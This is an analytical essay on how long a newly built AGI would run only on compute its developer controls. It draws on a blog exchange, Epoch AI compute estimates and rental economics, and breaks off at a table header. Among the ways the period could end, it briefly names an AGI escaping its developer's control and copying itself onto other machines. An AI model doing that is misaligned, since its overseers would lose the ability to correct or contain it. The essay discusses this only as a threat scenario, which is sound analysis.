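# How long a newly built AGI would run only on its developer's own compute

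## The question and the dispute it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can independently do virtually any work a human professional can do at a computer. If one company builds the first AGI, it will initially run only on chips that company controls. Later, it or an equivalent may run on most of the world's AI chips. The exclusive period is the time from the first working AGI until it or an equivalent runs on computing capacity ("compute") that the first AGI's developer does not control. How long this period would last is a separate question from when AGI arrives and how fast later models improve on the first.

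### One set of weights, many copies

A present-day AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the developer's chips run the model over an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little after each batch to improve the output. This can take months. Inference is the running of the finished model. The chips load the weights, take in a request and compute the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so a thousand machines with the same weights are all running the same model. Making another copy of the model takes no more effort than copying a large file, whereas a hospital that wants a second expert surgeon has to train another person.

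*Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), while one running copy needs only a few dozen. A cluster of 36,000 GPUs, at 36 per copy, could therefore run a thousand copies as soon as training ends.

Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them, and enough chips can run the model, whether or not the developer agrees.

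### Counting AGIs

The dispute over the exclusive period began with an attempt to count. Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024), in *Counting AGIs*, an online post, tried to estimate how many AGIs could run at once when the first one exists. Connor Stewart Hunter and Will Taylor wrote it as a project for a course on AI governance, and their method is a single division:

AGI population = available compute ÷ inference per AGI

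Both terms are rates in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic step on a chip. The upper term is the rate the developer's chips can deliver, and the lower term is the rate one AGI needs to work like one human professional.

To find the upper term, Stewart Hunter and Taylor reasoned backwards from training. A developer that has just finished a training run must have the chips that did it, and can switch them to inference. Dividing the run's total arithmetic by its length gives their speed. The example in the post takes a run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), roughly the largest that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, and a length of 100 days, which is common for leading models:

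2e29 FLOP ÷ (100 × 24 × 60 × 60 seconds) = 2.31e22 FLOP per second

This figure is a minimum. Epoch AI had argued that developers do best when they split their chips about evenly between training and inference. A developer that did so could double the figure by stopping all further training.

The denominator is far less certain. One method in the post uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 1e15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software. If each AGI needs that much compute, the compute in the example could run about 23 million AGIs.

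Another method starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14e23 FLOP to train. It needs 3.5e11 FLOP to generate each token, two operations for each of its 175 billion weights, so training it took as much compute as generating about 900 billion tokens. If that ratio still held for the 2e29 FLOP run, each token would take 2.2e17 FLOP. An AGI working at 13.33 tokens per second, the most demanding of the post's benchmarks for human output, would then need 2.96e18 FLOP per second, and the same chips could run only about 7,800 AGIs. The post favors this method least. If a token from a 2030 model instead takes no more compute than a GPT-4 token did, the post's estimate for that year is 6.1 billion AGIs. Its final range is tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, with most methods pointing to the upper part.

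Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar calculation for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They put OpenAI's inference capacity at about 480,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). They estimated that this could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. When they instead divided the same capacity by 1e15 FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain, they got only about 100,000. Compute capacity is also an imperfect measure of how many workers the chips could run, because inference depends on memory and on communication between chips as well. By a measure that includes these factors, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest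 work*.

### Byrnes's objection

In their post, Stewart Hunter and Taylor gave two reasons to expect the first AGIs to run only on the chips that trained them. Rivals would compete with the developer for any chips it might rent, and a government that built AGI would probably keep it off hardware outside the project. If other developers also reached AGI, they multiplied the AGI population by the number of projects, so two projects would double it.

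Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that for many purposes the total to divide should be the world's compute instead, if the AGI soon runs on most of it. For most planning he would include even consumer PCs, and would allow 1e14 FLOP per second for each AGI, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He added that the authors had a large language model in mind and he did not, so their estimates of the compute needed to run one AGI were partly about different things.

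The choice of base changes the head-count by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and a single training run need not use all of a developer's chips. This difference is small compared with the gap between 7,800 and 6.1 billion, so the objection matters less for the head-count than the assumption about inference does, though it matters a great deal for who is running the copies.

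In a second comment Byrnes listed what would have to hold for an AGI to stay where its developer put it. Turned round, his conditions give four ways for the period to end:

1. The AGI escapes its developer's control and copies itself onto other machines.
2. The weights and code leak, or somebody steals them.
3. Another developer reinvents the system, without needing the first one's weights.
4. The developer rents more and more chips, outbidding other customers because AGI earns more from each chip than they can.

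Byrnes allowed that a government or a careful company might refuse to run its AGI on servers it did not own. He thought this would bring only a "few-month period of containment" before AGIs were on most of the world's compute, unless the developer quickly used the time to do something that changed what came afterwards. He gave no calculation for the few months. His closest support for it is a remark that the leading developer at the time was only slightly ahead of many competitors and open-source projects. The guess therefore rests mainly on reinvention by other developers, and it would need revising if the gap between developers were much wider when AGI arrived.

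Taylor, replying for both authors, thought the period might be "substantial". He referred Byrnes to the part of the post that gives reasons AI might stay near human level for years: a technical ceiling, a government pause, a collapse in chip supply, restraint by the developers, or the time new training runs take.

Byrnes answered that he was asking where an existing model would be running, whereas these reasons concern how long AI stays at human level. A war over Taiwan, for instance, might stop the production of advanced chips for years, but the chips already in data centres could still run the AGI, and a thief could still copy its weights. He made a partial exception for restraint, which with luck might hold off escape, theft and rental. He thought it might also delay reinvention by a few months, until less cautious companies caught up.

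Taylor conceded that a plateau would not prevent theft, but he thought a barely general AGI would be less likely to escape than a superintelligent one. He expected the developer to gain access to more chips over time, though long contracts would tie up some of them and he was not sure how fast the rest would become available. Because he expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, he thought rivals would add only a "modest multiplier".

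The remark about rivals shows how different the two questions are, since a second developer doubles the number of AGIs but ends the exclusive period. Byrnes was right on the main point that AI could stay at human level for a decade even if the first AGI spread beyond its developer's chips within a week. But that does not establish his own estimate of a few months, and neither he nor Taylor tried to work out when each of the four endings would come.

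### Three durations

The exchange involved at least three lengths of time, which are easy to confuse. A plateau is how long the best AI stays at about human level. A lead is how long it takes before any rival has an equivalent system (this is also the rival's lag). Confinement is how long the first AGI runs only on compute its developer controls. Each can be long while the other two are short, as some invented cases show.

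Suppose a war stops the production of advanced chips, and for five years nobody can train anything better than the first AGI. In the first week, a spy copies the weights. A month later, a rival completes a training run that was already nearly finished, producing an equivalent system. The plateau in capabilities lasts five years, but the developer's lead and the AGI's confinement to its developer's compute both end within weeks.

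Now suppose the developer has found a training method that nobody else works out for three years. The developer wants revenue quickly, so within a month several cloud companies are serving the model to customers from their own chips. By the third month the developer has used the same method to produce a successor far beyond human level. In this case the lead is long, but the plateau and the confinement are short.

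In a hypothetical case of long confinement alone, a developer keeps its AGI in its own data centres for three years, without a leak or theft. Two months in, a rival finishes an equivalent model and offers it to anyone who will pay. Within half a year, there are models much better than either.

The exclusive period ends when either the AGI or an equivalent runs on compute that the AGI's developer does not control, so it lasts as long as the developer's lead or the AGI's confinement, whichever is shorter. The developer that kept its model in-house for three years had a lead of two months, so its exclusive period was two months.

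A plateau does not directly affect this estimate, but its cause may. Taylor pointed out that a government pause might stop all the companies near the frontier, leaving the leader at AGI and its competitors just short of it, which would lengthen the lead. Byrnes thought a pause probably would not prevent reinvention, though he said it depended on how the government carried it out. A purely technical ceiling would not protect the lead in this way, because it would not stop rivals from catching up.

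Rented compute is harder to classify. Byrnes asked how long the AGI would run only on compute its developer already owned, before it ran on most of the world's. A developer that rents a data centre and alone decides what runs there is using chips it doesn't own, but it still controls every copy of the AGI. Theft can end that control while almost all of the world's chips are still used for other things, as would happen if one intelligence agency took the weights and kept them to itself.

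## What counts as the developer's own compute, and how much of the world's it is

Byrnes asked how long an AGI would run only on compute that its developer already owned. If "owned" is taken literally, the answer for OpenAI and Anthropic is no time at all, because an AGI from either company would run on other companies' chips even during training. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips these two developers use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's main suppliers have been Amazon and Google, and this year it added CoreWeave and SpaceX.

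### Who decides what runs

A more useful test is who decides what runs on the chips. A developer controls a chip, owned or rented, if it can start, stop and replace programs on it without anyone's permission. A developer that rents a whole data centre can finish a training run in the evening and use the same chips to serve customers the next morning. Such rentals also last fairly long. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and Epoch AI, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives five years as a typical length.

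A developer can control the compute it rents even though the landlord has the machines in its building and could switch them off. The power to stop a program is much weaker than the power to choose which one runs, and many others can also stop it, including the electricity supplier and the government. If that power counted as control, no developer would control any compute. The landlord also has no right to start a copy of the AGI for its own purposes. It might do so anyway, but that would be theft of the weights.

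Ownership is a poor test of whether compute counts as a developer's own. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic decides what runs on Colossus 1 for as long as the contract lasts, and SpaceXAI cannot use those chips. Yet under an ownership test, an Anthropic AGI running there would already have spread to a competitor's compute.

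Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) get most of their compute from their parent companies, which own the chips and allocate some of them to the laboratory. Here it makes more sense to treat the whole company as the developer, because the same executives can move chips from ranking advertisements to running an AGI, though they can't move chips that outside customers have rented. A Google AGI could therefore start on DeepMind's allocation and expand to the rest of Google's internal fleet, but not to the chips Google rents out, without leaving its developer's control.

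Partner-hosted compute doesn't count as the developer's own. It consists of chips that a cloud company uses to serve the developer's model to the cloud company's own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses for this may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI can't reassign them to research, and it no longer gets a share of the revenue from them since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

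Anthropic's case is less clear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve its models, but Anthropic pays for the compute and books the sales as its own revenue. Epoch AI estimates that serving models through these partners used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and includes it in Anthropic's total. But a developer can pay for a chip without deciding what runs on it, and Epoch AI warns that a developer may lack operational control of compute its partners host. If the partner operates the service, that 10% would not count as Anthropic's own under the control test.

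A developer has even less control over a customer's own machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* set out a plan to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers there and at two other national laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and OpenAI has since confirmed the installation. The model's weights went to the laboratory. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account of the delivery, apparently from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), in which an OpenAI representative arrives with armed security and locked metal briefcases.

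The laboratory chose to run o3 on Venado and can stop running it. OpenAI presumably can't start or stop the model there, because the network is classified. If OpenAI made the same arrangement for an AGI, a copy would be running outside its control, however well the laboratory guarded it.

A harder case would be a sealed server that the developer installs in a customer's building and manages remotely. If only the developer can change what the server runs, it is much like a very small data centre that the developer rents. If the server has no outside connection, the developer relies on the seals to keep that control.

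### Five developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts different chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the same figure for an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100e. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to five American developers at the end of 2025. The last two columns compare each estimate with a world total of 16 million H100e in operation.

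| Developer | Compute (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world total | World total ÷ developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% | 9.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% | 13.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% | 16.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 4% | 25.2 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. The rest of the world's AI chips did other work, such as ranking the posts and advertisements people see or running smaller developers' models.

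The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to convert this into a number of chips. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending that year. This gave 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result.

Anthropic's figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The interval is wide because the estimate comes from a rival and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. The estimate could still be right, since Anthropic uses a lot of cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

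Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100e, that 3.4 million of this was running, and that DeepMind had a little under half of the running chips. Epoch AI says the last step involves a good deal of guesswork, and it calls the equivalent step for Meta "vibe-sy", so DeepMind's ranking below OpenAI in the table isn't reliable.

The world total is also uncertain, because nobody counts the chips in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take six. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips, and by late in the year it had cut this to weeks. This favours the higher figure, though chips can also spend time in a server factory before a cloud company receives them.

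Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e if the total is the 20 million sold. This leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The reports Epoch AI cites suggest that between tens of thousands and somewhat over a hundred thousand chips are smuggled in a year, and it would take millions to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies.

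Figures for 2026 are less complete. By the middle of the year, the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, of which SpaceXAI kept around 1.1 million after renting out Colossus 1. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic grew by about 200,000 H100e in six months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI infers from this that its capacity will more than triple. The world's stock is also growing quickly, but probably not quite as fast as the leading developers' compute, so OpenAI's share is more likely to have risen from 11% than fallen.

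### A factor of nine

Suppose OpenAI had built an AGI at the end of 2025 and put every chip it controlled to work running it. If the AGI later ran on all the AI compute in the world, the increase would be

16 million H100e ÷ 1.74 million H100e ≈ 9.2

The ratio of the world's compute to OpenAI's is about 7 if only 12 million H100e were in operation worldwide, and nearly 13 if the world total was 16 million and OpenAI's compute was at the bottom of its estimated interval. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If OpenAI had kept those chips for research, an AGI would have started on only the other half, and the increase would have been about eighteenfold. An AGI from Google would have had less room to grow, because the world had under five times as much compute as all of Google's running chips provided, including those it rents out.

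Counting in H100e probably exaggerates the gap for OpenAI, because the unit leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents includes both, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By that index, one GB300, a recent chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, a chip from the generation before, though its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. Blackwell chips made up most of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but even by mid-2026 they were only half of the world's by peak arithmetic. OpenAI could therefore probably have run more than 11% of the AGIs that the world's chips could run. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

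The assumed speed of inference alone can change the number of AGIs by more than this factor of nine. The method that Stewart Hunter and Taylor favour least gave about 7,800 AGIs at 13.33 tokens per second. At 1.16 tokens per second, the speed at which people type, it gives 90,234.

Other assumptions affect the estimates as much. GPT-4 may use only about a tenth of its weights for each token, and allowing for this raises Stewart Hunter and Taylor's GPT-4 estimate from 51,800 copies to 518,004. They also considered an AGI that is as capable as a person but needs a thousand tokens for every one a person would need, which lowers their brain-based estimate for 2030 from about 22 million AGIs to about 21,000.

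The share of the world's AGIs that the first developer could run doesn't depend on how much compute each AGI needs. If OpenAI's chips could run 10,000 AGIs, the world's could run about 92,000, and if OpenAI's could run 10 million, the world's could run about 92 million. So we can estimate the developer's share roughly while knowing almost nothing about how many AGIs there would be. This assumes that the same kinds of machine can run the AGI everywhere. The estimate would be badly wrong if home computers could run it too, since they aren't included in the 16 million.

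### Which machines could run a copy

Whether they could depends mostly on memory, at least if the AGI is a large language model. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in one byte, would fill 2,000 gigabytes. To generate tokens at a useful speed, the machine must hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its chips. The table shows how many chips that would take.

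| Chip | Fast memory | Chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 25 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 15 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 7 |
| RTX 5090 (a top gaming card) | 32 GB | 63 |

In practice data centres install H100s in servers of eight, so the smallest convenient installation is four servers, with 32 chips and 2,560 GB of memory. The spare 560 GB can hold the text and notes the model is using for each task. The chips can read the weights once and use them to advance many tasks together, but only if there is memory for each one. One loaded copy of the weights can therefore do the work of many AGIs or of hardly any, depending on how much memory is left over.

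Thirty-two H100s are a tiny part of the world's supply, and most large data centres with AI chips could host the hypothetical model. Older chips would also work because, as Stewart Hunter and Taylor point out, inference depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The type of chip is not much of an obstacle at present. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, which shows that a leading developer can adapt its software to three quite different designs. If an AGI needed an unusual processor, the relevant total would be the supply of that processor, and the factor of nine would not apply.

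A good home computer could store all 2,000 GB of weights on a large solid-state drive and read them in as needed. At 7 GB per second, a fast drive would take nearly five minutes to go through the weights once, which a model that uses all its weights must do for every token. A model that used a tenth of them per token would still need about 29 seconds for each token, whereas a human typist produces slightly more than one token per second.

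Sixty-three owners of top gaming cards could pool them over the internet, with each card holding one slice of the model. Each token has to pass through the slices in order, so if each hand-over takes 20 milliseconds, the hand-overs alone take 1.26 seconds per token, which is again slower than typing. The network could process many tokens at once, so its total output might not be negligible, but few people own such a card, and most of them would probably find this an inconvenient way to run an AGI. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of cards needed, though it might reduce quality.

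Byrnes assumes that consumer PCs count, which looks wrong for this model, but he wasn't assuming a large language model. He allowed 1e14 FLOP per second for each AGI, which is roughly what a top gaming card can do. By his figure, one gaming PC could run about one AGI if the system also fits in the card's memory. The world's compute would then include millions of home computers, and the first developer's share of it would be well below 11%.

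The two accounts can't both be right about the same AGI. The developers in the table are all building large language models, and those built so far need data-centre hardware, so the 16 million is the better total for an AGI built with their present methods. If Byrnes is right that AGI will need a different approach, the total should probably be higher, by an amount nobody can calculate yet.

### Three end points

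Even with control as the test, the end of the exclusive period could mean one outside copy in a basement or AGIs in half the data centres on Earth, and the dates may be years apart. There are three end points worth separating:

1. **First outside copy.** The AGI or an equivalent runs on any chips that the AGI's developer doesn't control. For the hypothetical model this takes about 32 H100s.
2. **Second operator.** An organisation other than the developer runs the AGI or an equivalent at scale. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a tenth of the developer's own compute seems reasonable. For OpenAI at the end of 2025 that was 174,000 H100e, rather less than Colossus 1.
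3. **Majority.** AGIs, whoever runs them, use more than half of the world's AI compute, which was about 8 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The third needs 250,000 times as much hardware as the first. A developer could reach the first end point on the day it announced its AGI, by sending a copy to a government laboratory as OpenAI did with o3, and nobody else might get a copy for years afterwards. The first outside copy still matters, because the developer may have no way to get it back, but it is a poor measure of how long the developer has the AGI more or less to itself. The second operator is a better measure. Microsoft would easily pass the threshold if it served an OpenAI AGI on the scale that Epoch AI thinks possible for OpenAI's current models, up to about 435,000 H100e.

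Byrnes's guess of a few months was about the majority end point, because he was asking when AGIs would be on most of the world's compute. That end point doesn't have to come last. A developer that kept renting more chips could in principle reach it while controlling every copy, with no outside copy and no second operator. By the control test, the developer's exclusive period would still be running, though Byrnes would say the AGI had already spread. Rental, Byrnes's fourth ending, therefore closes the period only in the majority sense.

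The endings also differ in who could bring them about. Chinese companies together have about 1 million H100e, which is several times what a second operator would need but far short of a majority of the world's compute. Google couldn't reach a majority alone either, even if it ran AGIs on every chip it owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together have 71% of the world's compute, so they could reach a majority, but they would first have to take back many of those chips from the customers renting them.

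## Renting more chips: how fast the developer could spread the AGI itself

The AGI's developer might get most of the world's compute by paying more for the chips than their present customers do. Byrnes thought it would keep doing this "until the whole world is saturated". In his example, Company A can make AGIs that replace highly skilled people in any remote job, even that of founding a company, and Company C rents out cloud compute. His argument has four steps:

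1. An AGI earns more from an hour on a chip than any other program does.
2. Its developer can therefore pay more for the chip than any other customer.
3. Cloud companies rent to whoever pays most.
4. The AGI's earnings pay for more chips, which earn still more, until there are none left to rent.

A commenter, ryan_b, replied that this would take too long to matter just after launch. The revenue has to come from customers who don't have AGI, and they need time to decide to spend. Cloud companies also have contracts with other customers, which limit how soon they can free any compute, however much the developer offers. So ryan_b expected the first round of purchases to bring the AGI only a small fraction of the world's compute, though even that could enormously increase the number of AGIs.

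Byrnes's mention of company founders partly answers the point about customers. A developer that couldn't wait for other firms to decide could have its AGIs start new firms and sell finished software or designs. These firms would still need buyers, but they wouldn't have to persuade them to replace their staff.

Byrnes responded to Stewart Hunter and Taylor's doubt about rival bidders that if the other bidder also has AGI, it doesn't matter who wins the auction, because the chips will run AGIs either way. This is correct for the majority end point, but the exclusive period has already ended in the other two senses if a rival is running its own AGI at scale.

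His answer leaves out a rival that is close to AGI but doesn't have it yet. It would already have a profitable product, and its investors would have a strong reason to fund a training run that might let it catch up. It could bid almost as much for chips as the leader, and the chips it won would not be running AGIs.

### What an AGI would have to earn

Whether an AGI can outbid other programs depends on how many chips it needs. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, imply that long rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so $2 is a reasonable round figure.

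An H100 can perform at most 1.979e15 8-bit operations per second. If an AGI needs 1e15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, it uses about half an H100 and costs about $1 an hour to run. By the method that Stewart Hunter and Taylor favoured least, it needs 2.96e18 FLOP per second, so it uses about 1,500 H100s and costs about $3,000 an hour. The AGI is cheaper than a professional paid $100 an hour only if it needs fewer than 50 H100 equivalents.

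Byrnes's first step therefore holds easily under the low cost estimate but fails under the high one. An AGI that cost $3,000 an hour to run would have a few buyers, perhaps for work that no available person could do in time, but its developer would have little reason to rent most of the world's chips until it had made the AGI cheaper to run.

Some companies also earn a lot from the AI chips they already use. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate it was using a little under half of them to rank posts and advertisements. At $2 an hour, the chips used for ranking would rent for about $14 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that improvements to Meta's recommendation systems over several years could easily have added tens of billions of dollars to its annual revenue. A developer would have to offer Meta well above the market price to get those chips.

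Anthropic's accounts are the best available evidence on what a leading developer earns from compute. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Revenue was nearly $7 per dollar spent on serving customers. Anthropic could therefore have more than tripled the compute that served customers, without renting more, if it had stopped its research.

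Anthropic's return on compute fell when it expanded quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Compute and infrastructure expenses over the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, about $9.8 billion of it in the third quarter. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $1.73 per dollar of compute. Compared with the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $4.3 billion more on compute and took in $5.4 billion more in revenue, or $1.26 for each extra dollar spent. Some of the new compute went to research that may pay off later, so this understates what the chips will eventually earn. But Byrnes's cycle depends on the return from the next chip, which was much lower than the average that quarter.

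The same accounts weaken ryan_b's point about slow customers. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Businesses can evidently increase their spending very fast when a product is useful, at least if it is a tool for their existing staff.

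Growth did slow, from about 146% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a few months in which Anthropic's models compared badly with competitors' and expects growth to pick up. If thezvi is right, the slowdown supports the point about near-AGI rivals, since OpenAI took some of Anthropic's business without a system far ahead of Anthropic's.

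### Chips that somebody else is using

A developer that can pay enough can quickly get chips that are already running, even from a competitor. The clearest case is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100e, which SpaceX began handing over in the month it announced the terms, and the full fee was due after a ramp in May and June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal also fits ryan_b's expectation well. It moved only about 2% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, but that equaled a quarter of what Anthropic had at the time.

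The two companies have since enlarged the arrangement. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, two and a half times the fee agreed in May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, but there is no contract for this. SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September was 1.7 gigawatts.

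Speed and flexibility seem to be expensive. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e:

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

This is about three times the price of a long rental in August 2025, far more than a 30% rise would explain. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is also paying SpaceX a large premium. In the third quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to compute bought on short terms. A developer with AGI could presumably afford such prices more easily, but they still suggest that the cost of each additional chip rises steeply well before any one buyer has a majority.

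Most of the compute now in use isn't for sale in this way, because other customers hold it on contracts that typically last five years. If the world's stock of chips had tripled every year, only the 0.8% that were between four and five years old would come free over the next year. To get other chips already in use, the developer would have to pay the present customers to give them up. A customer that earns $3 from an hour of chip time would probably give it up for $6, so ryan_b went too far in treating contracts as a limit that money could not change. But the developer would have to negotiate with many customers, and some, such as banks and hospitals that depend on a service, might refuse at almost any price.

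The cloud companies might refuse too. So far they have sold a great deal of computing capacity to Anthropic, which competes with their own models. Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that cloud companies might favour their own models when allocating computing capacity, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

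This risk would be greater with AGI. Google can rent chips to Anthropic today and still expect its own models to compete. If it believed that a rival's AGI was about to take over most of its business, it might keep every chip for its own lab, even if that meant losing a lot of rent. SpaceX could soon do the same, because the fixed periods in its agreements with Anthropic end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

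### From signing to running

Renting new chips avoids displacing existing customers, but a large contract takes far longer to reach full size than the few weeks CoreWeave needs to install hardware. In late September 2025, Meta reportedly signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave, worth about $2.3 billion a year until 2031. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2 billion, and no customer provided more than 10% of it except two that were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year. So about half a year after signing, Meta had at most about a third of the capacity it had agreed to rent.

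A fault in a new generation of chips can delay all its buyers at once. In early 2025 many of Nvidia's GB200 servers sat unused for months after delivery because their racks overheated.

Anthropic's purchases show the same gap on a larger scale. In eleven months it signed agreements for 14.8 gigawatts, for about $517 billion, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), citing figures The Information compiled from October 2025 onwards. It had already reserved another 1 to 2 gigawatts before that. Yet it expects to have only a little over 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and about twice that in 2027. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic started with 1.4 gigawatts, so a year of very heavy buying will have raised its capacity to about two and a half times what it was.

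Money did not remove the physical obstacles to adding compute. Amazon and Microsoft have long backlogs, and Anthropic turned to smaller cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners because they already had land and electricity. TeraWulf, one of its builders in upstate New York, was competing for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' new stadium and brought in workers from other areas at extra cost. Anthropic has lowered its minimum site size to 50 megawatts. It has also reportedly paid about $3.4 billion to secure 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, although Reuters could not verify this, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. AGIs might plan such projects better, but people would still have to do the wiring.

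Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If other large customers do the same, then when an AGI first works, customers will already have bought most of the chips that will start running over the following year.

### How long a majority would take

A simple model illustrates how much these limits matter, though it is not a forecast. The developer starts with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, out of 16 million in operation worldwide, and runs the AGI on every chip it has. World compute triples each year, as it did in 2025. The developer doesn't buy out any existing contracts but takes a fixed share *s* of all new supply from the first day.

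If world compute has grown to *W* million H100e, the developer has 1.74 + *s*(*W* − 16). It reaches half of the total when

*W* = (16*s* − 1.74) ÷ (*s* − 0.5)

With all new supply, *W* is 28.5 million, and world compute reaches that level in a little over six months. The table also gives the times if world compute only doubles each year, because Epoch AI thinks current spending growth is consistent with anything from a doubling to a tripling.

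| Developer's share of new supply | Months to half of world compute, supply triples yearly | Months, supply doubles yearly |
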